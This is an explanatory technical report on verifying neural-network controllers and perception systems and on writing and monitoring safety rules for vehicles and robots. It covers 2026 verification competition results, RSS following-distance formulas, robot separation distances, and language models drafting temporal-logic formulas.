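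These networks suited verification because they were small and their inputs were physical quantities with clear meanings, so engineers could write rules like "if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, command a turn". Researchers formulated ten such properties. Checking one property on one network originally took anywhere from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property within a limit of 116 seconds per combination. They proved 139 and found counterexamples for the other 47. The winning tool needed only about two seconds for many of the proofs.

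### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, has compared neural network verifiers since 2020. The organisers run all tools on rented computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer, which discourages guessing. In 2026, 13 tools took part, up from the seven that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and the main track grew from 16 sets of problems to 24.

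α,β-CROWN won. It combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, and it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108 problems solved. An intentionally simple entry, which searched for counterexamples and then tried straight-line bounds without splitting, solved 1,551 problems, only 544 of them with proofs. The lack of splitting probably explains much of the difference, though this entry also ran without a graphics processor.

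Participants vote on which problems enter the main track, and almost a third of the total comes from one set that uses tiny text classifiers with 30 inputs, so the 94% is not the chance that a verifier will succeed on a new network. Results for individual sets are more useful to an engineer.

| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | Range covered by each problem | Result of α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
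| Aircraft turn commands (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Large regions of distance, angle and speed | 139 proved, 47 violated, of 186 |
| Remaining life of a mechanical part | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | Mostly changes of 5–40% in some sensor values | 45 proved, 17 violated, of 62 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 | 123 proved, of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | Every pixel value changes by up to 1–15 units | None proved, 36 violated, of 45 |
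| Indoor objects seen by a robot | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | The camera moves by about 0.01 mm or turns very slightly | 93 proved, 6 violated, of 100 |
| Photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 | From one pixel to narrow changes in all of them | 18 proved, of 18 |

The winning verifier had no trouble with VGG16, the largest network in the table, but failed to solve 77 cases for a transformer that was among the smallest. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 consists of simple operations, and the verifier has to consider only a narrow set of images around each photograph. Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models and many recent vision systems, combine their inputs in more complicated ways that are harder to bound. The designers of the transformer test set had also removed the images that were easy to prove.

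The transformers in the competition are much weaker than anything a carmaker would use. They have two or three layers, sort small images into ten categories, and classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than the competition's winner. That may be a real advance, but these problems are badly suited to exposing false proofs because their designers removed nearly all images with known counterexamples. ACT also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere in the competition.

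Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually makes it less accurate. One set of test problems uses networks trained this way to sort images into ten categories. For pixel changes of up to 2/255, the most robust network labels 84% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 66%. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures for the same design fall to 57% and 35%. Even with networks trained this way, some proofs didn't finish within 1,000 seconds.

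The traffic-sign result is the most worrying for drivers. Two of the three networks label more than 95% of German test signs correctly, but a high test score doesn't rule out mistakes on slightly altered images. α,β-CROWN found an altered image that changed the network's answer in 36 of the 45 problems, and it couldn't settle the other nine. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) credits the discovery of this weakness to Szegedy and colleagues, who found that even the most accurate networks could fail after changes too small for a person to notice.

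### The network on paper and the network in the car

A verifier normally analyzes a network as if it calculated with exact real numbers. The computer in a car rounds every result, so even the order of additions can change the answer. A computer that keeps eight significant digits gets 0 for 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 if it works from left to right, and 1 if it subtracts first. Graphics processors often change the order from one run to the next to save time.

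Szász and colleagues showed that a verifier can be sound for a network computed with exact arithmetic and still miss outputs that the deployed network produces because of rounding. None of the verifiers they tested was sound for deployed networks. They used networks designed to exploit rounding, and an ordinary network is much less likely to behave so differently once deployed. But the result matters to buyers, because a malicious supplier could design a network that passes verification and misbehaves in the product.

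If developers fixed the number format, rounding and order of operations in the product, a verifier could follow exactly the same steps. Another approach is to verify the program itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 test programs in C, from single units to whole networks, with known correct verdicts. Developers can use them to check whether a verifier handles rounding correctly. A safety argument should record the software, hardware and number format for which the proof holds, and developers should redo the proof if any of them changes.

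Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. Ladner and colleagues list one wrong or unsupported answer for α,β-CROWN, 58 for nnenum and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. These counts include only mistakes the organisers could detect. For most problems nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The organisers hope eventually to require every proof to be checkable by a separate, simpler program. Until then, an assessor can reduce the risk by running two independently written verifiers.

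### From the network to the moving vehicle

A proof that ACAS Xu commands a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead doesn't show that the turn prevents a collision. Whether it does depends on the speed of both aircraft, how quickly they turn and what the system commands a second later. To prove that the aircraft stay apart, a verifier has to analyse the closed loop, in which the network's command moves the vehicle and the vehicle's new position becomes the network's next input.

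Bak and Tran analysed the ACAS Xu prototype by starting from every possible near-collision and working backwards to see whether the aircraft could have got there from a safe distance. They generously assumed perfect sensors, instant responses to every command and an intruder that flies straight, but the method still usually found a near-collision in less than a minute. In one case, the drone was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back into it.

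Random simulation would have had trouble finding many of these cases. When the aircraft flew at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced about 17 near-collisions on average. When one aircraft was climbing or descending towards the other's altitude, there was only about one near-collision per 21 million encounters. The backward search also found failures at combinations of speeds that never led to a near-collision in the simulations.

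Bak and Tran did obtain a proof for a modified system that rounds the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the network. Rounding leaves a finite number of inputs, so the verifier can check a network of any design by running it on each one. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. It holds only if the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 1,100 to 1,300 kilometres per hour), which is faster than most drones can fly.

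The more common method works forwards and computes reachable sets. A reachable set contains every state the vehicle could be in at a given moment. Suppose a car's position is between 10 and 11 metres along a road and its speed is between 30 and 30.2 metres per second. A tenth of a second later, its position is between 13 and 14.02 metres. The verifier bounds the commands the network could give for any of these states, works out where those commands could take the car and repeats the calculation for the next step. If no reachable set touches an unsafe state, the vehicle is safe for the whole period the calculation covers.

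The verifier has to round each set outwards to keep it sound, and the extra width carries over into the next step. After many steps the set may touch an unsafe region that the real vehicle could never reach. In that case the answer is "unknown", even if the controller is perfectly safe. (Some vehicles compute reachable sets while driving, but over much shorter periods.)

### Cruise control, aircraft and drones in ARCH-COMP 2026

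A second annual competition, ARCH-COMP, tests closed-loop verifiers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results, which cover four tools and 12 benchmark problems.

In the cruise-control problem, a network with five layers of 20 neurons each adjusts a car's acceleration ten times a second. Another car is about 80 to 100 metres ahead and starts to slow down. The verifier has to prove that the gap stays above a safe distance, defined as 10 metres plus the distance the following car travels in 1.4 seconds, or about 52 metres at the starting speed. All four tools proved this, taking between 0.12 and 3.2 seconds.

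This proof covers very little driving. Each car's starting speed may vary by only 0.2 metres per second. The car in front brakes at 2 metres per second squared, about a quarter as hard as in an emergency stop, and is still travelling at about 23 metres per second when the proof ends after five seconds. The network also receives the exact distance to the car in front. On a real road, sensors and perhaps another network would have to estimate it. The fastest tool, immrax, treated the controller as if it reacted continuously instead of ten times a second. This simplification changed the verdict on another problem.

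| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Proved in 3.2 s | Proved in 2.9 s | Proved in 0.5 s | Proved in 0.12 s |
| Aircraft altitude (VerticalCAS), slowest descent, moderate pilot | Proved in 0.2 s | Proved in 0.3 s | Proved in 0.02 s | No result |
| Drone reaching a set height | Proved in 33 s | Proved in 3,466 s | Unknown | No result |
| Spacecraft docking | Unknown | No result | Unknown | No result |

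VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, tells a pilot to climb or descend. In the benchmark, the pilot's aircraft is about 130 feet above another one and descending towards its altitude. It must stay more than 100 feet above or below the other aircraft for ten seconds. Each command leaves the pilot some choice in how sharply to respond, so the tools analyzed two cases, one where the pilot always chooses the middle option and one where the pilot always chooses the worst.

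When the aircraft starts by descending at 19.5 feet per second, the rule holds for both pilots. At 22.5 feet per second it holds for the moderate pilot but fails for the bad one, and at 25.5 or 28.5 it fails for both. The tools agreed on every case they tried. A failure here doesn't mean a collision, because the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds apart horizontally. But the result at 22.5 feet per second shows how much a proof can depend on an assumption about people. An engineer who modelled only the moderate pilot would have a valid proof, but the system would still break the rule if a real pilot responded like the bad one.

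The drone problem is harder because the drone's motion has 12 variables. A network with three layers of 64 neurons must bring the drone to a height of about one metre within five seconds, from any starting point up to 0.4 metres away in each direction and with similar variation in starting speed. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting states into 1,024 smaller sets and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers made each of the six starting ranges a hundred times narrower, which left a trillionth of the original set.

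No tool solved the docking problem, although the controller behaved well in simulations. None of the controllers in the competition has more than a thousand neurons, so closed-loop verification is still limited to networks far smaller than the largest in VNN-COMP.

### Why faster verifiers won't be enough

Researchers are making network size less of an obstacle to verification. The ACAS Xu checks that once took days now take seconds, and α,β-CROWN can prove some properties of a network with 138 million parameters. Nvidia's driving model is more than ten times larger and has to handle a much wider range of images. Tools may eventually be able to verify such a model, helped by faster hardware and networks designed for verification.

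The lack of a specification is another obstacle, and more computing power wouldn't remove it. Suppose a verifier could prove instantly that a pedestrian detector gives the same answer when every pixel changes by up to 1/255. The proof would be valid, but it wouldn't cover fog, which changes most pixels by far more than that. It also wouldn't cover an unfamiliar vehicle, such as a tractor pulling a boat, whose image may not be close to any photograph in the test set.

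In ordinary driving, too, an image from a moving car will almost never match a labelled test photograph to within 1/255 in every pixel, so proofs about those photographs cover practically none of the images the car will meet. The proofs are still useful for comparing networks and for finding weaknesses before release, as with the traffic signs. However, an assessor who is told that a perception system is "formally verified" should ask which inputs the proof covers.

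Some researchers try to describe realistic changes by training another network to produce them. One VNN-COMP set uses such a generator to slant handwritten digits, and six tools solved all 72 of its problems. These changes are more realistic than independent changes to each pixel, and a benchmark for aircraft taxiing uses the same approach. But the proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. If the generator can't produce fog, or produces it badly, the proof doesn't apply to real fog. The engineer would need evidence that the generator is realistic, and most of that evidence would come from testing.

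### What engineers can prove today

Verification is still feasible for small learned controllers. Their inputs are usually quantities such as distance, speed and angle, so engineers can write down what the controller must do, and there are few enough inputs to cover the whole operating range. Verification is also feasible for networks that estimate how long a machine part will last. In the aircraft-maintenance set from Collins Aerospace, seven tools solved all 62 problems, including checks that the estimate moves in the right direction when certain sensor values change.

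A closed-loop proof can also cover the machine's whole run, not just the first five seconds. An engineer can train an additional network, called a certificate, that marks each state of the machine as approved or not approved. The verifier then has to prove that every approved state obeys the safety rule and that the controller never takes the machine from an approved state to an unapproved one. If both hold, a machine that starts in an approved state obeys the rule for as long as it runs. The verifier only has to check one step ahead, so errors don't build up as they do with reachable sets.

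VNN-COMP includes 12 certificate problems for simple control tasks with two to six variables. Three tools solved all of them, proving six certificates and finding counterexamples to the other six. Two tools also solved all 80 problems in a set about a drone that moves in two dimensions. The certificate for the drone is a Lyapunov function, which works like energy and must keep falling until the drone settles. The networks in both sets have at most a few thousand parameters, but unlike the image proofs, the proofs for these networks cover whole regions of states in which the machine operates.

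These proofs also rest on a model of how the machine moves. In the Lyapunov set, that model is a small network trained to imitate the drone's physics, so the guarantee applies to the real drone only as far as the imitation is accurate. Gusts of wind or a heavier battery could make the real drone leave the approved states. Engineers can allow for some of these effects by adding a range of disturbances to the model, but this makes the proof harder to find.

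The way a controller is trained can greatly affect how long it takes to verify. ARCH-COMP has two versions of a robot controller that must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the version trained in the ordinary way, on single points, and 2.3 seconds to verify the version trained on sets of states. A team that plans to verify its controller should therefore consider the verifier when choosing a training method.

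The racing drone that Bahnam and colleagues built would probably be harder to verify than the benchmark drone. Its control network is the same size, but it issues 500 commands a second instead of ten, so a tool would have to compute reachable sets through 2,500 decisions for a five-second flight instead of 50. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that frequent control steps are what made another of their problems, balancing a pole on a cart, too hard for most tools. A proof for the racing drone would also have to assume a limit on the error in its estimated position. That estimate depends partly on a camera and the network that detects the gates, and nobody can write a complete specification for that network.

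## Writing the safety rule as a formula

Safety rules for a whole vehicle or robot are easier to write than rules for the neural network that processes its camera images, because they mostly concern distances, speeds and times. Engineers often write them in signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for statements about how measured quantities change over time. A verifier can try to prove before deployment that the system satisfies an STL formula. A monitor can check the same formula on the machine's trace, the time-stamped sequence of measurements it produces while running.

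### Always, eventually and until

The simplest STL formulas compare a measurement with a number, as in "gap ≥ 43.2 m" for the distance to the car in front, a figure calculated below. Engineers join such comparisons with "and", "or" and "not", and add three operators for time. "Always" requires a condition to hold at every moment, "eventually" requires it to hold at least once, and "until" requires one condition to hold up to the moment another becomes true. Each time operator can have a time window, so "eventually within 2 seconds" sets a deadline.

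A formula has a margin, a signed number that measures by how much a trace satisfies or violates it. This margin, called "robustness" in the research literature, is positive when the trace satisfies the formula and negative when the trace violates it (*Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, 2023). For "gap ≥ 43.2 m", the margin at any moment is the gap minus 43.2. "Always" takes the smallest margin in its window, and "eventually" takes the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

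Suppose a car measures the gap once a second:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (m) | 50 | 47 | 44 | 42 | 41 | 45 |
| Margin of "gap ≥ 43.2 m" | 6.8 | 3.8 | 0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 | 1.8 |

The same drive can pass or fail depending on which of two reasonable rules the engineer writes. The rule "the gap is always at least 43.2 m" has a margin of −2.2, the smallest number in the bottom row, so the car broke it by 2.2 metres. A looser rule might be "whenever the gap is below 43.2 m, it is back to at least 43.2 m within 2 seconds". The gap first fell below 43.2 m at 3 seconds and had recovered by 5 seconds, so the car satisfies this rule, with a margin of 0.8.

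Engineers can also use the margin to tell whether sensor error could change a result. If each measured gap may be wrong by up to a metre, the margin of either rule may be wrong by up to a metre too, so the breach by 2.2 metres is certain but the pass by 0.8 metres is not. The margin is harder to interpret when a formula mixes quantities. For "gap at least 43.2 m and speed at most 20 m/s", it is the smaller of a number of metres and a number of metres per second, which means little unless engineers first decide how many metres of gap should count the same as one metre per second of speed.

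### What a monitor can decide from an unfinished trace

A monitor has to check the safety rule while the drive is still going on, so *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) gives it three possible verdicts. The monitor reports "true" if every possible continuation of the trace would satisfy the rule, "false" if every continuation would violate it, and "undecided" otherwise. Later events therefore cannot change a "true" or "false" verdict.

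| Rule | Can a monitor report a violation? | Can it report satisfaction? |
|---|---|---|
| Never collide | Yes, at the collision | No, a collision could still come |
| Eventually arrive | No, the car could still arrive | Yes, on arrival |
| Arrive within 30 minutes | Yes, after 30 minutes | Yes, on arrival |
| Whenever the gap is too short, eventually restore it | No | No |
| Whenever the gap is too short, restore it within 2 seconds | Yes, after 2 seconds | No, it could still fail later |

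Logicians call a rule a safety property if a finite piece of the trace is enough to reveal any violation, as with "never collide". "Eventually arrive" is a co-safety property, because a finite piece of the trace is enough to confirm it. The fourth rule in the table is neither, because however long the monitor runs, the gap could still recover, and after any recovery it could become too short again. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) gives the general form of this problem, "s occurs infinitely often", which no finite trace can confirm or refute, so a monitor for such a rule runs forever without reaching a verdict.

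Adding a deadline solves the problem for most practical rules. "Restore it within 2 seconds" is a safety property, and it is also closer to what the engineer meant. An investigator can check any of these rules against the log after a drive ends, but by then the monitor can no longer prevent anything.

A monitor can sometimes decide whether a rule holds before its time window ends. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) shows how to compute a range for the margin when part of the trace is still missing. After the first three samples above, the margin of "always at least 43.2 m for 5 seconds" can't exceed 0.8, since later samples can only lower it. The fourth sample lowers this upper limit to −1.2, so the monitor can report the violation two seconds before the window ends.

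Monitoring a safety rule assumes that a violation shows up in the measurements. Bollig describes a system in which an error does not change the observable trace, so no monitor can detect it. In another of Bollig's examples, the error always shows up eventually, but the delay has no upper limit. An engineer writing a rule about worn brakes, for instance, has to check that brake wear changes some sensor reading and find out how soon.

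### A safe following distance for cars

A monitor for the rule "never collide" would report a violation only at the moment of impact. A useful rule has to trigger the alarm while the car can still stop. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, gives a way to calculate when the alarm is needed in several traffic situations, the simplest of which is one car following another in a single lane.

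*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts from the worst case. The car in front, travelling at speed v_f, brakes as hard as it can, at a rate B. The car behind, travelling at v_r, accelerates at its maximum rate a during its response time ρ, then brakes at a rate of at least b until it stops.

While responding, the rear car covers v_r·ρ + ½a·ρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ. Stopping from a speed v at a braking rate b takes a distance of v²/2b, so the rear car needs another (v_r + aρ)²/2b. The front car stops within v_f²/2B. The minimum gap is the difference between the two totals:

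d = v_r·ρ + ½a·ρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B, or zero if this is negative.

For two cars at 20 m/s (72 kilometres per hour), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the rear car travels 10.4 metres while responding and 57.8 metres while braking from 21.5 m/s. The front car stops in 25 metres. The minimum gap is therefore 43.2 metres, slightly more than the two-second rule's 40 metres.

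The formula compares only the cars' stopping positions, so the proof also has to rule out a collision before they stop. The proof assumes that b is smaller than B, which means that once the two cars have the same speed, the front car slows down faster and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the formula covers both.

When the gap falls below 43.2 metres, RSS requires the car to start braking at a rate of at least b within the response time, and to keep braking until the gap is long enough again or the car has stopped. RSS doesn't forbid the short gap itself, because another driver can cut in and create one. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes each RSS rule as a pair of a condition that the car can check now and a response that keeps it safe from then on. This makes RSS convenient for monitoring,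 since the monitor needs only the current positions and speeds.

It also means that 43.2 metres is the right limit only while both cars drive at 20 m/s. In the table of samples, the gap shrinks by three metres in a second, so the cars can't both be holding that speed. If the front car has slowed to 18 m/s, the minimum gap rises to 47.9 metres. A fixed limit would then accept a gap almost five metres too short while the cars were getting closer, so the monitor should recalculate the limit at every sample.

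### How far the RSS guarantee reaches

The proof is sound, and *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a computer-checked proof using the theorem prover KeYmaera X. It covers following distances and shows that the rule prevents collisions in the model and that the distance is optimal. This partly answers the objection in *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) that nobody could derive the consequences of RSS because its rules existed only as equations of motion, not as logic. But a proof can't show that the numbers in the formula are right, and the result depends heavily on them.

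| Change to the assumptions | Minimum gap at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| None | 43.2 m |
| ρ = 0.3 s and a = 2 m/s², values that Hasuo quotes | 34.1 m |
| The car behind brakes at 6 m/s² | 23.9 m |
| The car in front brakes at 9.8 m/s² (1 g) | 47.7 m |
| The car in front can stop instantly | 68.2 m |
| The car behind is on ice and brakes at 1 m/s² | 216.5 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the parameters involve a tradeoff between safety and usefulness. If a car assumes others brake gently, it may hit one that doesn't. If it assumes they can stop instantly, it has to treat every car ahead as a stationary obstacle, and traffic can't flow normally. The researchers want regulators to choose the parameter values. Others have since tried to fit these values to recorded traffic, including traffic on German highways, in studies that *eRSS-RAMP* (2024) cites.

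The most detailed published criticism is by Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*. It isn't fully independent, because Weast worked at Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time and funded the research. The three confirmed the formula for ordinary situations but found that it can miss a collision that happens during braking. Suppose a car is following a loaded truck, both at 20 m/s. The truck can brake at only 4 m/s², and the car at 8. The formula gives a negative minimum gap, so any gap counts as safe. But the car gains 0.9 metres on the truck during the half-second response, and another 1.5 before it has slowed to the truck's speed. A gap of less than 2.4 metres therefore ends in a crash.

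The original proof is correct under its assumption that the car behind brakes less hard than the one in front. But realistic figures for a truck violate this assumption, and the formula then gives a dangerous answer with no warning. Koopman and colleagues add a term to the formula for this case.

Their second criticism is harder to answer. Braking depends on ice, slopes, curves, tyres and brake temperature, and a car doesn't have exact values for these, even for itself. For a car on ice behind one on a good surface, both at 25 m/s, they calculated a minimum gap of more than half a kilometre. A proof for all weather has to allow for ice, but nobody would accept a car that left such a gap on a dry summer day.

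Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operating domain into many small domains, such as "flat and dry" or "steep with ice patches", each with its own limits on braking and its own proof. The car then estimates which domain it is in. In near-freezing weather, for example, it would switch to a cautious domain before reaching a bridge. This makes the rule practical, but the guarantee holds only if the car has recognised the road conditions correctly. They acknowledge that the uncertainty remains and argue that it is easier to manage in this form. That seems right, though recognising the conditions may depend on a learned component.

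Some events violate the assumptions no matter how carefully engineers choose the numbers. A falling boulder can stop the front car faster than any brakes could, and a car that swerves out of the lane can reveal a much slower one just ahead.

The best-known claim about RSS is that there would be no accidents if everyone followed it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this isn't a promise about actual roads, though critics sometimes read it as one, because a car surrounded by others on a highway can't stop one of them from driving into it. Mobileye's follow-up, *Vision Zero* (2019), also limits the guarantee to accidents that result from driving decisions when all road users comply. For a single car among human drivers, RSS offers a proof that the car won't cause certain kinds of collision. This proof matters a great deal for liability, but passengers care about all collisions, so a safety argument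 still needs crash statistics for the rest.

Sources also disagree about how cautious RSS is. Mobileye presents it as a way to drive assertively without blocking traffic, whereas *ScenePilot* (2026) calls RSS distances intentionally conservative, which it describes as desirable for safety guarantees but unhelpful for generating difficult test scenes. Both descriptions can be accurate, depending on the parameters. At 20 m/s, the parameters Hasuo quotes give a shorter gap than the two-second rule, and the ones in the worked example give a longer one.

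### The separation distance around a factory robot

Factory safety engineers use a similar calculation for robot arms that share a space with people. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 calls the result the protective separation distance. If a person comes closer than this, the arm has to slow down or stop. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, explain its six terms, which the arm's controller adds together:

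S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The example in the table is an imaginary arm moving at 1 m/s towards a worker. The arm needs 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.4 seconds to brake evenly to a stop. The worker walks towards it at 1.6 m/s, the usual assumption for walking speed.

| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person walks before the arm has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) | 0.80 m |
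| S_r | How far the arm moves before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| S_s | How far the arm moves while braking | ½ × 1 × 0.4 | 0.20 m |
| C | How far a hand or arm can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | Assumed | 0.15 m |
| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | Assumed | 0.05 m |
| Z_r | Error in the robot's position | Typically about 0.1 mm | 0.00 m |
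| S | Protective separation distance | Sum | 1.30 m |

The worker's own movement accounts for more than half of the total. RSS lets a car assume that other drivers behave reasonably, but this rule allows for a worker who walks straight at the machine. The rule assumes a top walking speed, so a worker who runs can reach the arm before it stops.

Engineers may calculate the distance once from worst-case values or continuously from the current speeds. Either way, they must use the longest possible reaction time. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that this must include worst-case computing times and allow for hardware faults, so a neural network that usually finds the person in 30 milliseconds but sometimes takes 200 counts as taking 200. The same framework leaves out the stopping distance because it is meant to keep the arm from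 ever having to stop. This shortens the required distance, but the arm still needs the omitted space if it does have to stop.

Small inconsistencies between the terms can also matter. Himmelsbach and colleagues calculate a distance of 2.92 metres for an arm moving at 2.5 m/s. Their totals imply that the arm takes half a second to react and half a second to stop, but they use a data sheet's stopping distance of only 0.07 metres. An arm that slowed evenly from that speed in half a second would travel 0.63 metres, which would bring the total to about 3.5 metres.

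### Exceptions, conflicts and vague words

A monitor checking the rule "the worker is always at least 1.3 metres from the arm" would report a violation whenever a worker walked up to an arm that had already stopped, even though the rule looks like a direct translation of the standard. Adding the necessary exception gives "whenever the worker is closer than 1.3 metres, the arm is at rest within 0.5 seconds". An engineer might add that the arm then stays at rest until the worker has moved away. In STL, however, "until" also requires the worker to move away eventually, or within the time window if the formula has one. If the worker stays to finish a repair, the monitor reports a violation although nobody is in danger.

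RSS also had to handle an exception to the rule that whoever hits a car from behind is responsible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this rule blames the wrong driver when the front car rolls backwards down a hill, so they wrote separate definitions for cars moving towards each other.

Exceptions can make a rule less safe if the machine applies them in the wrong situation. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose ignoring the walking distance when the approaching object is a transport vehicle and not a person, which shortens the separation distance by more than half. The robot treats the object as a vehicle if a thermal camera detects nothing warmer than 24 °C. They note that a warm vehicle would only slow the robot unnecessarily. Mistaking a person for a vehicle is dangerous, and their measurements show that this could happen. One of their two cameras could not distinguish a person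 from the background at 2.5 metres or more, although the robot needed to recognise people at up to four metres.

Rules can also conflict. In the school-bus case, Waymo's feature for moving out of the way of priority vehicles sometimes overrode the duty to stay stopped. RSS avoids one conflict by never requiring a car to speed up because another is approaching fast from behind. Otherwise, a car between a braking vehicle and a fast-approaching one would have to brake and accelerate at the same time. Because RSS's rule for following other vehicles only limits acceleration, a car can calculate the limit for each nearby vehicle separately and obey the strictest.

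A program can check whether at least one trace satisfies a set of rules, but this is a weak test. Two rules may be compatible on an empty road but leave the car with no permitted action when it is boxed in. Engineers should therefore also check that the rules permit at least one action in every situation they are meant to cover.

Some safety rules use words that have no obvious measurement. Two of the five principles behind RSS tell drivers not to cut in "recklessly" and to be "careful" where visibility is limited. Turning these words into formulas means choosing numbers that no traffic law supplies. Koopman and colleagues describe a street with parked cars, any of which could be hiding a child. An automated car could hardly move if it assumed that a child was about to run out from behind every one. They suggest that the car slow down according to the evidence, for example when children are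 nearby, and much more when a ball rolls into the road. A program can check such a speed limit only if the perception system can recognise a ball.

### Rules over learned representations

Many rules for robots depend on a concept that no sensor measures directly, such as whether the gripper is holding an object. Engineers usually train a separate detector for each concept. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes using reference images instead. An existing vision network turns each camera image into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is usually similar for similar scenes. The engineer supplies a few reference images of, say, an empty gripper. The condition "the gripper is empty" holds when the current image's embedding is within a chosen distance of a reference image's embedding. Formulas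 can then apply "always", "eventually" and "until" to this condition as before.

In one example the threshold is 0.409, and the distances in four successive frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The margin of "the gripper is always empty" is about −0.02, because in the last frame the robot has picked up the object. Unlike a margin of −2.2 metres, this number has no physical meaning, so an engineer can't use it to judge how serious the violation is.

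The threshold largely determines what the rule means. Kapoor and colleagues set it in two ways, both using recordings in which they know when the condition holds. One picks the threshold with the best F1 score, a combined measure of false alarms and missed detections that reaches 1 when there are none. The other uses conformal prediction, a statistical method for choosing a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. For each recording, they note the largest distance at which the condition held, then sort these values. With 99 recordings and a permitted error rate of 10%, they would take the 90th smallest value as the threshold. The monitor then has at least a 90% chance of catching every frame in which the condition holds in a new recording, provided the new recording was made under the same circumstances as the old ones.

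| Test | Result of embedding temporal logic | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated vehicle reaching or avoiding places | F1 of 0.80–0.85 | None |
| Simulated arm stacking blocks | F1 of 0.897 | 0.852 for the best other method |
| Simulated arm sorting blocks | F1 of 0.593 | 0.585 for the best other method |
| Simulated arm picking and placing | F1 of 0.961 | 0.992 for the best other method |
| Recordings of real robots, five tasks | F1 of 0.813 | 0.390 for a vision-language model |

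The monitor also recognised the order of the steps in four of the five real recordings. These results are promising for a method that needs no new detector, but they fall far short of what a safety function requires. The method's large lead over the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-2B doesn't show how it would compare with current models, because Qwen2-VL-2B is a small model from 2024.

Conformal calibration raised the share of goal arrivals that the simulated vehicle's monitor detected from 83% to 93%, but the share of its reports that were correct fell from 87% to 79%. Whether this tradeoff is safe depends on the condition being monitored. False reports that "the robot is near a person" cause unnecessary stops, but a lenient threshold for "the gripper is holding the object securely" makes the robot more dangerous because the monitor will more often report a secure grip that doesn't exist.

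### Formulas drafted by language models

Most industrial requirements exist only in ordinary language, and translating them into formulas by hand is slow and error-prone. Early translation programs accepted only restricted forms of English. Language models are now the most common approach, according to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026), and they outperform earlier neural translators. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) sees language models as a way to make monitoring accessible to more engineers, but warns that they misread context and that people must still check the formulas.

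*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) found that the best translation systems were nearly perfect on existing benchmarks. But those benchmarks tested only whether a system got the logical structure right, not whether it linked words such as "worker" or "near" to the right measurements in a new setting. Most of the research also concerns linear temporal logic, an older relative of STL that has no measured quantities or clock times. As *ReasonSTL* (2026) notes, translators for that logic don't have to handle physical units or numerical thresholds, where errors in a following-distance rule are most likely.

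Larger test sets are appearing. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) uses 218,871 pairs of requirements and formulas from 13 fields, including cars, aircraft and factory automation. It compares its translator with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are several generations behind the models an engineer would use in late 2026. Current models probably make fewer mistakes, but even rare mistakes matter when a system has many rules. If a model translates each rule correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only a 37% chance of translating 100 rules without a mistake. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) therefore combines checks on the meaning of a drafted formula with conformal prediction, which Kapoor and colleagues also use for their thresholds.

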